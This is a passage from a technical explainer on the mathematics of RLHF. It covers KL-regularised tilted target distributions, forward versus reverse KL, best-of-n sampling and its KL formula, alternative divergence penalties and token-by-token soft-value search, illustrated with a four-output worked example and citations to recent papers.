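Two imperfect policies show how much this matters. One matches the target in the example except that it never gives A, and it spreads A's probability over the others in proportion to their probabilities under the target. Its reverse KL is 0.16 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because the target gives A 15% of the time. The other policy puts 10% of its probability on a piece of gibberish that has a one-in-a-million chance under the target. Its forward KL is 0.11 nats and its reverse KL is 1.06. If a policy can match the target exactly, both divergences are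 zero at that match. Minimising them can lead to different policies when the network can't represent the target or training stops before reaching it.

The two directions of KL also require different samples. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's outputs, so a policy-gradient algorithm can minimise it, but forward KL is an average over the target's outputs, which nobody can sample directly. One remedy is to sample outputs from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and use them as supervised training examples. Fan shows that this reward-weighted training is exactly a forward-KL fit to the RLHF optimum.

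The method depends on the starting policy covering the good outputs. A small batch from that policy often contains no D, and at β = 0.5 a D would carry 403 times the weight of an A. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with the same kind of learning signal made nearly identical updates when the reference model covered the good outputs, but their updates differed when coverage was poor. Reward-weighted training performed about as well as standard baselines. Fan argues that the weighting makes a supervised warm-up practically unavoidable.

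The choice between forward and reverse KL is older than RLHF. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared the two as ways of moving a reinforcement learning policy towards a distribution weighted by estimated value. Reverse KL had the stronger theoretical guarantees, though tests with discrete actions showed little difference.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) connects the direction of the KL divergence to forgetting, using a model with an old and a new cluster of behaviour. Let w be the probability the policy gives to the old cluster. If the clusters don't overlap, forward KL on new data alone contains the term log(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest at w = 0, so training wipes out the old behaviour however well the policy had learned it. Minimising reverse KL to a target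 that includes the old cluster keeps w at the target's value.

That comparison changes both the target and the direction of the KL divergence. By the same formulas, forward KL to the full mixture would also settle on the right w, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that mixing a share of old examples into the training data preserves the same share of old behaviour. RLHF retains old behaviour mainly because its target is a tilt of π0, and π0 contains that behaviour.

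A tilted target can only reweight outputs the reference model could already produce. An output with a starting probability of one in a billion needs a score about 20.7β higher than the rest to become as likely as all of them combined. That gap is about 20.7 when β = 1 and about 1 when β = 0.05.

### Reinforcement learning or inference

Korbak and colleagues argue against the reinforcement learning frame by considering reward maximisation and divergence minimisation separately. Reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term, as when GPT-2 filled pages with "Paris". Divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. As an example, they cite the method that Khalifa and colleagues proposed as an alternative to REINFORCE, which minimises forward KL to a target and gets results comparable to penalised RLHF. Korbak and colleagues infer that RLHF succeeds because of divergence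 minimisation, not reward maximisation.

A defender of the usual frame can fold the penalty into the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) + β log π0(y) − β log π(y).

RLHF then maximises the average of r′. This looks like reinforcement learning, except that the reward changes whenever the policy does. Such a reward can be derived from the Bayesian account, but Korbak and colleagues point out that nothing in reinforcement learning explains why anyone would choose it.

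The argument shows that something must constrain the distribution, but not that it is wrong to describe the process as reinforcement learning. J and −β · KL(π ‖ π*) differ only by a constant, so they rank all policies identically, and no measurement of a trained policy could favour one description over the other. The descriptions differ in what they lead researchers to try and in how well they extend to runs that don't use the standard objective.

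Training without a penalty is the hardest case for the Bayesian frame, because the tilted formula divides by β and so defines no target when β = 0. Lambert shows such a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with a checkable reward. Over about a million episodes, the reward rose while the divergence from the reference model increased and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert describes as healthy. Even with a penalty, the target need not be fixed in advance. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller to adjust β during training and hold the KL divergence at a chosen value.

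One participant in the forum discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper argued that a well-tuned PPO run can do without the KL penalty because clipping already slows changes to the policy. Korbak replied that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so training still amounts to updating a prior. This reply is only partly convincing, because clipping slows the changes but doesn't specify a target distribution.

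Very small values of β are easier to interpret. Suppose correct outputs get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the target solves it 99.6% of the time, and correct solutions keep their relative frequencies. The target is very nearly the reference model conditioned on being correct. Sampling from it on the training problems would therefore not produce the drop in pass@128 that Yue and colleagues saw with a small penalty, which suggests that real training runs approximate Bayesian inference poorly.

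#### The square-root pattern

Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian view doesn't explain a regularity in RLHF training curves. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model throughout training.

Part of the pattern follows from an approximation for slight tilts, where the gain in average score is approximately σ√(2 · KL) and σ² is the variance of the scores under the reference model. In the example, the gain divided by √KL is 1.34 at β = 2, 1.39 at β = 1, 1.40 at β = 0.5 and 1.30 for a policy that always gives D, so the gain stays roughly proportional to √KL throughout.

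But these are the optima for different values of β. A training run usually has one β and passes through policies that may not be optimal for any value. The calculation gives the highest score available at each distance, but it doesn't explain why actual runs should trace a curve of the same shape.

### Whether to keep any randomness

Participants in the forum discussion disagreed most sharply about whether randomness is worth keeping. A critic argued that training should often aim for a deterministic policy, because a model should give whichever answer looks best given what it knows. The critic saw staying close to web text as a stopgap until designers can specify what they really care about, including any variety they want.

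The miniature case gives this some support. Even if the reward model were perfect and scored D at −1, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would still assign 20% probability to A, the useless answer. The average true reward would be 1.23, compared with 2 for a policy that always gave C. A remains in the posterior only because the reference model often produced it.

Korbak replied that a perfect reward model may be an unrealistic assumption, and that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Web text might be valuable in itself, since it contains human knowledge and rules of reasoning and may already be roughly in line with human preferences. If so, training only needs to adjust that distribution, and the reward model only needs to be reliable on text that resembles it. The original example supports Korbak's view, because the reward model rates D highest and only D's low starting probability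 keeps it at 29%.

Another participant gave a more pessimistic argument for staying close to existing data. If people never learn to give good feedback on something as hard to judge as whether a model is telling the truth, staying close limits how far training can exploit their mistakes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) sets out the usual safety argument for such a limit, which rests on the fact that KL heavily penalises actions the reference model would almost never take. This protects against bad outcomes only to the extent that the reference model makes them rare.

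Some researchers hope that the tuned model will predict text conditioned on a known fact, such as "a helpful assistant wrote this". The mathematics doesn't determine which fact the model is conditioned on, because rewards for helpful answers fit both text by a helpful assistant and text by an assistant pretending to be helpful, and the posterior can contain both.

When asked about models that query search engines or hold conversations, Korbak conceded that a decision-maker should arguably settle on the single best action in each situation. The case for keeping a spread of outputs is stronger for a system meant to store knowledge and common sense. Whether to keep that spread therefore depends on what the model is for and how much its designers trust the reward, neither of which can be determined from the equations.

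### When the optimum itself loses variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the reference model's fluency and diversity. However, the tilted distribution strictly preserves only the relative frequencies of outputs with equal scores, and overall variety can increase or decrease.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, analyse a reward that makes it fall. They score each output by its own log-probability under the reference model, so the more typical an output is, the higher its reward. Putting r = log π0 into the tilted formula gives a distribution proportional to π0 raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1 every starting probability is squared and rescaled:

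| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Tilted by the reward-model score | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.35 |
| Tilted by log-probability | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from 0 for one certain output to 1.39 for four equally likely ones. With the same penalty at the same strength, outputs are more varied under one reward and less varied under the other. Human raters don't score log-probability, but a reward model that favours familiar-sounding text would also reduce variety. The loss would then come from the target distribution itself, and better inference would only reproduce it more accurately.

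Sharpening of this kind can still help when a model's more likely answers tend to be its better ones. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance between true reward and log-probability. In the miniature case, the more likely answers are mostly worse, and the average true reward drops from 0.55 to 0.36. On reasoning tasks, Tomihari and Sato report that sharpening raised log-probability, and that whether accuracy also rose depended on how well accuracy and log-probability were aligned.

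Their work also clearly illustrates the split between modelling and inference, because three procedures share this target: sampling from it at run time, penalised reinforcement learning, and distillation from samples. Distillation matched or beat the run-time sampler with much less compute per answer. Sharpening each token's probabilities also takes little compute, but it doesn't reach the target. Suppose an answer begins with X 60% of the time, followed by one of six equally likely endings, and with Y 40% of the time, followed by one fixed ending. Squaring the token probabilities and renormalising raises the chance of X to 69%, whereas doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers raises the chance of Y to 73%, since each X answer had only a 10% chance to begin with.

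### Learning the target from feedback

So far the reward model, and therefore the target, has been fixed. When developers collect new comparisons during training, the outputs they show to raters determine what the reward model can learn. The inference frame has a known weakness in this setting. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that a learner has to consider how its actions affect what it will observe later, and that the popular "RL as inference" approach neglects this. They show the approach performing poorly even on very basic problems.

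Suppose raters have never seen a certain kind of answer, and it is equally likely to be worth +4 or −4. Its average estimate is 0, so a tilt based on averages treats it like the useless output A, even though a few ratings could show that it is the best answer available. O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the framework with a small change that provably performs well. They connect it to Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were true. This objection does not apply when the reward model is frozen, because nothing the policy writes can change the scores.

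*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) studies the case where the learner must discover the reward by sampling. In each round, the learner chooses a distribution π, draws an output from it and sees a noisy score. Its loss for the round is β · KL(π ‖ π*), the shortfall in J derived above, and its regret is the sum of these losses over all rounds.

Small errors in the scores add little to this loss. If the learner picks only the output with the highest estimated score, an error can change its choice and lose reward in proportion to the error. A tilted distribution shifts only slightly, and the loss grows with the square of the error. If errors shrink like 1/√t over 10,000 rounds, they sum to about 199, but their squares sum to about 9.8. This is why Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh get regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas regret in ordinary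 reward maximisation typically grows with the square root. They build on earlier work showing that learning to sample can need much less deliberate exploration than learning to optimise.

The algorithms still explore. One tilts by the highest score still plausible for each output, so the unseen answer above would count as a 4 and soon be tried. Another applies Thompson sampling to tilted distributions. The advantage also shrinks as β falls, because the logarithmic regret bound is proportional to 1/β. As β approaches zero, the problem becomes finding the single best output again, with the usual regret. Regret is measured against π*, so low regret doesn't guarantee that π* was a good target.

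Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove logarithmic regret for a setting closer to RLHF, where the learner sees comparisons instead of scores. Their algorithm draws one output from the current policy and one from the previous policy, records which the rater prefers, refits the reward model, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry raters and a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

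### Penalties other than KL

Wu and colleagues' result covers a whole family of penalties. An f-divergence is the average, under π0, of a convex function f of the ratio π/π0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual RLHF penalty. For suitable f, the optimum is

π*(y) = π0(y) · h((r(y) − λ)/β),

where h is the inverse of the slope of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With the usual penalty, h is an exponential and the formula reduces to the tilted distribution. The exponential is thus a consequence of choosing KL, and with another penalty the literal Bayesian reading no longer applies.

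Researchers have tried alternatives to the KL penalty because it may be too weak where the reward model is least reliable. Suppose a rare output scores 20 points above all the others at β = 1. Under the KL penalty, the tilted distribution multiplies that output's odds relative to the others by about 485 million. A mixed penalty, which also penalises the squared change in the ratio of new to original probability, raises the output's probability only about tenfold. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work where this mixed penalty reduced overoptimisation.

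When scores are modest, the mixed penalty gives almost the same probabilities as plain KL with a larger β. In the four-output example, the mixed penalty at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.09, while plain KL at β = 3 gives 0.37, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10. If two penalties are compared at the same β, one may therefore seem better shaped when it is only stronger.

A forward-KL penalty has the opposite effect here, giving D 56% at β = 1, because it mainly penalises a policy for abandoning the reference model's common outputs and only lightly for promoting a rare one. Wu and colleagues nonetheless cite work on image-generating models in which a forward-KL penalty reduced problems with unfamiliar outputs. Their regret bound grows at the same logarithmic rate for every penalty it covers, with a constant that depends on f, so choosing among them requires experiments.

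## Drawing many outputs and keeping the best

Best-of-n literally searches over outputs, without training or a KL penalty. The distribution of the winning outputs is nevertheless close to the tilted distribution that RLHF training is meant to produce.

### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. If no two outputs have the same score, y wins in exactly the cases that separate these two events:

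π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

In the four-output example, F is 0.50 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.95 for C and 1 for D. With n = 4, the best draw is A with probability 0.5^4 = 0.0625, B with probability 0.8^4 − 0.5^4 = 0.347, C with probability 0.405 and D with probability 0.185.

| n | A | B | C | D | Mean score | Exact KL (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
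| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 |

Unlike the tilted distribution, best-of-n can't multiply any output's probability by more than n, because it can select an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it.

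### The usual formula for the divergence

The last column of the table is the formula that researchers commonly use for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. To derive it, suppose every output is so rare that the same one practically never turns up twice. Let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For ordinary draws, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of n such values has density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by that factor. The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over winners, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

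KL(π_n ‖ π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. In the four-output example, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats, the value for a policy that always gives D.

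The formula is accurate when repeated outputs are unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For moderate n, repeats are unlikely among long, open-ended answers, but not among one-word answers or when the model answers a prompt almost the same way every time. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the selected output. In the example at n = 4, it averages 0.61 nats, between the exact 0.57 and the formula's 0.64.

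Researchers compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, and using the formula in such a plot makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

Moving far from the reference model takes many samples. Best-of-1,000 moves at most 5.9 nats, and moving 10 nats would take at least 60,000 samples for every prompt. Most of the gain in win rate comes from small values of n. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected output beats a fresh draw from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 99. In the example, the rate at n = 4 is 78%, counting a tie as half a win.

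### How close the winner comes to the tilted distribution

At β = 1, best-of-4 has a penalised objective J of 1.71 − 0.57, or about 1.15, compared with 1.23 for the tilted distribution. As the Bayesian account showed, this shortfall is β times the divergence from the optimum, so best-of-4 is only 0.08 nats from the distribution RLHF would aim for. It is slightly less efficient than tilting, since a tilted distribution that was also 0.57 nats from the reference model would have a mean score of 1.80 instead of 1.71.

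The loss arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while tilting also uses their size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example where the loss is larger. Three outputs have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle output is barely better than the most common one, yet best-of-10 returns it 54% of the time, because it still ranks above the common one and the best output is often not among the ten drawn. Best-of-10 moves 1.23 nats from the original distribution and has a mean score of 0.42, while a tilted distribution at the same distance would average 0.53. Best-of-n comes near the optimal curve only at around n = 50.

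The two distributions can also be identical. The factor n·u^(n−1) is proportional to exp((n − 1)·log u), so best-of-n is the tilted distribution for a reward of β(n − 1)·log u plus any constant. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only exact match when scores are all distinct. An exact match requires the scores to have a finite upper limit and their shortfalls from it to follow an exponential distribution. No finite list of outputs meets this condition, but a long list can come very close. For d equally likely outputs with scores of this shape, the gap at n = 10 is about 0.16/d² nats.

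#### The argument for long outputs

A more general equivalence holds in the limit of long outputs. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assume that a model draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and that the score is a sum of bounded per-token scores. They let the number of samples grow with length as n = e^(mδ), where δ is the allowed divergence per token.

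Under these assumptions, an output's score depends only on how often each token appears in it. The chance that a draw's token frequencies diverge by d from the usual ones is roughly e^(−md). A batch of e^(mδ) draws will therefore almost certainly include frequencies at every divergence up to δ and none much beyond it. The best draw has the highest-scoring frequencies within that range. The best policy under a KL limit of δ per token produces the same frequencies, so the divergence between its output distribution and that of the best draw, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

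Real tokens depend heavily on the ones before them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a score that adds up over neighbouring stretches of text. The same limit holds, so the result does not require independence. The additive score is harder to justify, because a reward model usually gives a whole answer a single score, and a false sentence near the end can ruin an otherwise good answer.

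The number of samples is a larger obstacle. At δ = 0.1, an output of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 10^43. If n is kept to a practical size, the permitted divergence per token shrinks towards zero as outputs get longer. The theorem also controls only the gap per token, so the total gap could still grow with length, provided it grew more slowly than m.

In small numerical tests, best-of-n came closer to the optimal policy than these conditions suggest. Yang and colleagues generated random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs. For every n up to 1,000, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal policy with the same KL budget. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the gap stayed below 0.5 nats. But random rewards rarely include the isolated, extreme scores that make the two methods differ most.

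#### Heavy-tailed scores

If scores lie between 0 and R, the gain in mean score can't exceed R·√(KL/2), so limiting the divergence also limits how far training can raise the score. This bound fails when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* how policies within any KL limit, however small, can then have arbitrarily high mean scores. A policy can put a tiny probability on an output with an enormous score, and the KL penalty grows far more slowly than the reward. With heavy-tailed scores, the average of exp(r/β) is also infinite, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

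Best-of-n still behaves reasonably, because it can multiply a rare output's probability by at most n. Zhang and colleagues consider scores for which the chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). A bell curve has θ = 2, and a tail counts as heavy when θ is below 1. The gain from best-of-n is then at most of order (log n)^(1/θ). Raising n from 10 to 1,000 triples log n, which multiplies the bound by about 1.7 for a bell curve and by 9 when θ = 0.5.

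The two methods are therefore not equivalent when scores are heavy-tailed, and best-of-n is the safer one. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its scores always have a maximum, though it may be very large. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to stretch the scores artificially for some of their experiments.

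#### What follows for RLHF

The equivalence helps explain why best-of-n often has a better trade-off between reward and KL than policies trained by reinforcement learning, a pattern Yang and colleagues set out to account for. No policy has a better trade-off than the tilted distribution. If a trained policy does worse than best-of-n at the same divergence, its training did not reach the optimum, and a better reward model would not fix that. The equivalence also suggests that much of the improvement from modest RLHF requires no new ability, since best-of-n improves outputs by a similar amount just by choosing among those the reference model already writes.

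The theorems compare best-of-n with an exact optimum for a single prompt, so they don't show that RLHF training is equivalent to best-of-n. Training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so feedback on one prompt changes the answers to others, and a long run can move much further from the reference model than best-of-n can with any practical n. The equivalence also doesn't show that the scores are right. Best-of-16 and a tilted distribution with a small β both return D most of the time, even though D relies on an invented fact.

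### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs as before, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero and ordinary sampling as β becomes very large. If β stays fixed and n grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the tilted distribution, because a larger batch represents the reference model more accurately.

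*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence of this method from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The divergence is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of exp(r/β) divided by its squared mean, both taken under the reference model. In the four-output example, V is 1.64 at β = 1, so with 100 samples the divergence is at most 0.016 nats. Ordinary best-of-100 returns D more than 99% of the time.

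| | A | B | C | D | Mean score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 |

With four samples, the soft version is still well short of its target, but its mean score is close to 1.32, the best possible for the 0.18 nats it moves. Strong tilting still takes many samples, because V can grow exponentially as β falls.

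Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study the soft version with an imperfect reward model. They find, both in theory and in experiments, that smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Some of that benefit may come from optimising less. Soft best-of-4 returns D less often than ordinary best-of-4, but its mean score is also much lower. The formula for π_n allows fractional values of n, and at about n = 2.3 ordinary best-of-n has the same mean score as soft best-of-4 while returning D only 11% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n ignores the size of the scores, which wastes information when they are accurate but limits the influence of a badly inflated one.

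### Coverage and the right number of samples

If the reward model were perfect, more samples would never hurt. With an imperfect one, the best n depends on the size of its errors and on coverage, or how much probability the reference model already gives to good outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this precise by comparing a method with some better policy π⁺ that it is trying to match. They measure coverage by

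C = average of π⁺(y)/π0(y) over outputs drawn from π⁺.

A small coefficient means good coverage. In the four-output example, a policy that always gave the good answer, C, would have a coefficient of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If the good answer had started with a probability of one in a million, the coefficient would be a million.

ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its true reward falls short of π⁺'s by less than about √C · ε. Drawing more samples can't overcome this limit, because the reward model might be wrong about exactly the outputs that π⁺ prefers.

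For best-of-n, the guaranteed loss is roughly

R · C/n + √n · ε,

where R is the range of the true reward, and the expression leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as those of π⁺. The second term comes from the cap on probabilities. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times more likely, so the average squared error on winners can be up to n times its usual value. Extra samples beyond some point therefore raise the bound, and Huang and colleagues construct problems where the actual loss grows in this way.

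With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the two terms balance at about n = 460, where the bound on the loss is about 0.04. With 10,000 samples the bound rises to 0.10, while the limit for any method is about 0.003. In general, the loss at the best n shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), more slowly than the limit, which shrinks in proportion to ε. On some problems, no choice of n improves on the ε^(2/3) rate.

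Best-of-n is near-optimal under a stricter measure of coverage, which uses the largest ratio π⁺(y)/π0(y) instead of the average. If that ratio is modest, a batch a few times that size will almost certainly contain a suitable output, and the loss again shrinks in proportion to ε. The two measures agree when answers are either right or wrong and π⁺ is the reference model restricted to right answers. For example, if the reference model is right 1% of the time, both equal 100. They can differ greatly when π⁺ strongly favours a few outputs within a broad spread.

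#### A penalty that doesn't depend on n

In best-of-n, a single number sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimisation. The alternative from Huang and colleagues, called InferenceTimePessimism, separates them. It aims for the distribution

π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in each output's probability ratio, instead of KL. Outputs below the threshold get nothing, and above it probability rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially.

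In the four-output example with β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, which give a mean score of 1.95. A tilted distribution with the same mean score gives D, the highest-scoring output, a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.25. The straight line therefore relies less on the highest score for the same apparent gain.

To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws n outputs and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through outputs one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r − λ), and returns the first it accepts. In the example, it never accepts A, accepts B 20% of the time and C 60%, and always accepts D. The number of samples it needs grows like R/β, whereas the same procedure for the tilted distribution can need exponentially many, growing like exp(R/β). Samples beyond that point only make the approximation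 more exact, so a larger n doesn't optimise harder against the reward model. If β is chosen well, the loss matches the √C · ε limit up to a constant.

The new method beat best-of-n in some experiments but not all. Huang and colleagues tested both with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using four reward models and 8,192 samples per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also slightly favoured the new method, because they chose its best β for each case but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They suspect the results are close because these answers are either right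 or wrong, and best-of-n should already be near-optimal in that case.

### Training on the winners

Best-of-n repeats its search for every prompt. To avoid this, developers can draw n outputs for each training prompt, keep the best, and fine-tune a policy on it as if a person had written it. The trained policy then needs only one draw to produce the kind of output that previously took n. Meta used best-of-n outputs in this way to fine-tune Llama 2, and RAFT, a method from 2023, uses the same idea. Later methods such as BoNBoN, BOND and variational best-of-n train a policy to match the whole distribution π_n.

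Fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward KL divergence from π_n to the policy. Repeating the process also compounds the effect of the search. If a policy imitates best-of-4 perfectly, its F is the fourth power of the original, and drawing the best of four from the new policy gives (F^4)^4 = F^16. Two rounds with four samples each therefore equal best-of-16, and five rounds equal best-of-1,024, using 20 samples per prompt instead of 1,024. In the four-output example, the probability of D rises from 5% to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three.

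Repeatedly training a policy to imitate the best of n outputs is the clearest way to turn a search over outputs into a search over policies. Each round can multiply an output's probability by at most n, but these changes compound across rounds, as do the effects of errors in the scores. Imitation is imperfect in practice, and a policy trained on limited data may also learn incidental features of the winning outputs.

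Keeping only the best output discards the information in the other samples. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use the whole batch. As in the derivation of the tilted distribution, the adjusted reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) is the same for every output at the optimum. In the four-output example at β = 1, it equals the raw score before training, ranging from 0 to 3, and is 1.23 for all four outputs once the policy reaches its target. The method penalises differences in adjusted reward among outputs to the same prompt, which raises the probability of outputs for which it is still too low and lowers that of the others.

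Zhang and Zhang prove that a single output from the trained policy can have an expected reward close to that of the best of K outputs from the policy that generated the data. The guarantee requires good coverage and subtracts terms for the remaining training loss and the strength of the penalty. It also covers data from an older version of the policy, which is common when generation and training run in parallel.

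Compounding made a large difference in their experiments on mathematics with checkable rewards. The method averaged 33.0 on five benchmarks when the reference model stayed fixed, and 46.6 when they periodically replaced it with the current policy. Each replacement also weakens the restraint that the original reference model provides, because repeated rounds act like a single round with a smaller β.

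## Searching token by token

Best-of-n scores an output only after the model has finished writing it, so a draft that goes wrong in its first sentence uses as much compute as a good one. A search that works token by token can drop bad drafts early, but it requires a way to judge unfinished text.

### Text generation as a tree

The possible outputs for a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and a finished output is a path from the root to a leaf. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version for language models in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action appends one token. The model receives a score only when it produces the token that ends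 the output.

PPO mixes the token-by-token description with the bandit one, because its second network estimates the expected remaining reward at every token.

### Why unfinished text needs a different score

A reward model's training loss compares only finished outputs, so it doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes, the beginnings of outputs. Running the reward model on the text so far is therefore an unreliable shortcut. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving prefixes any scores. For example, it could score every finished output correctly and every prefix 0.

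Suppose that, in the four-output example, A and B begin with the token u, while C and D begin with v. The reference model then starts with u 80% of the time. If the reward model scores both prefixes 0, guidance can change only the second token. The average score rises from 0.75 to 0.99, compared with 1.76 for the tilted distribution at β = 1.

The right score for a prefix is its soft value:

V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β)],

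where the average runs over the reference model's own ways of finishing the text. The soft value lies between the average score of those continuations and the best score among them. It is close to the average when β is large and close to the best when β is small. If 1% of continuations score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 and the soft value at β = 1 is 5.4.

With soft values, the tilted distribution becomes a rule for choosing one token at a time:

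π*(token | prefix) = π0(token | prefix) · exp((V(prefix + token) − V(prefix))/β).

At β = 1, the first token in the example works out as follows.

| First token | Starting probability | Average of exp(score) | Soft value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.80 | 0.625 × 1.00 + 0.375 × 2.72 = 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| v | 0.20 | 0.75 × 7.39 + 0.25 × 20.09 = 10.56 | 2.36 | 0.62 |

The same rule then gives A 38% and B 62% after u, and C 52% and D 48% after v. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293, which together are the tilted distribution from the Bayesian account.

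The soft value of the bare prompt is 1.23, the same log Z as before. Multiplying the token rule along a path makes all the values in between cancel. As a derivation in *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) shows, this leaves

β log(π*(prefix)/π0(prefix)) = V(prefix) − V(prompt).

For u, both sides equal −0.73. A perfectly trained policy and its reference model therefore determine the value of every prefix, up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

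Without such a policy, exact soft values are infeasible to compute because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Practical methods estimate these values, and differ mainly in where the estimate comes from and how many drafts they keep.

### Steering a single draft

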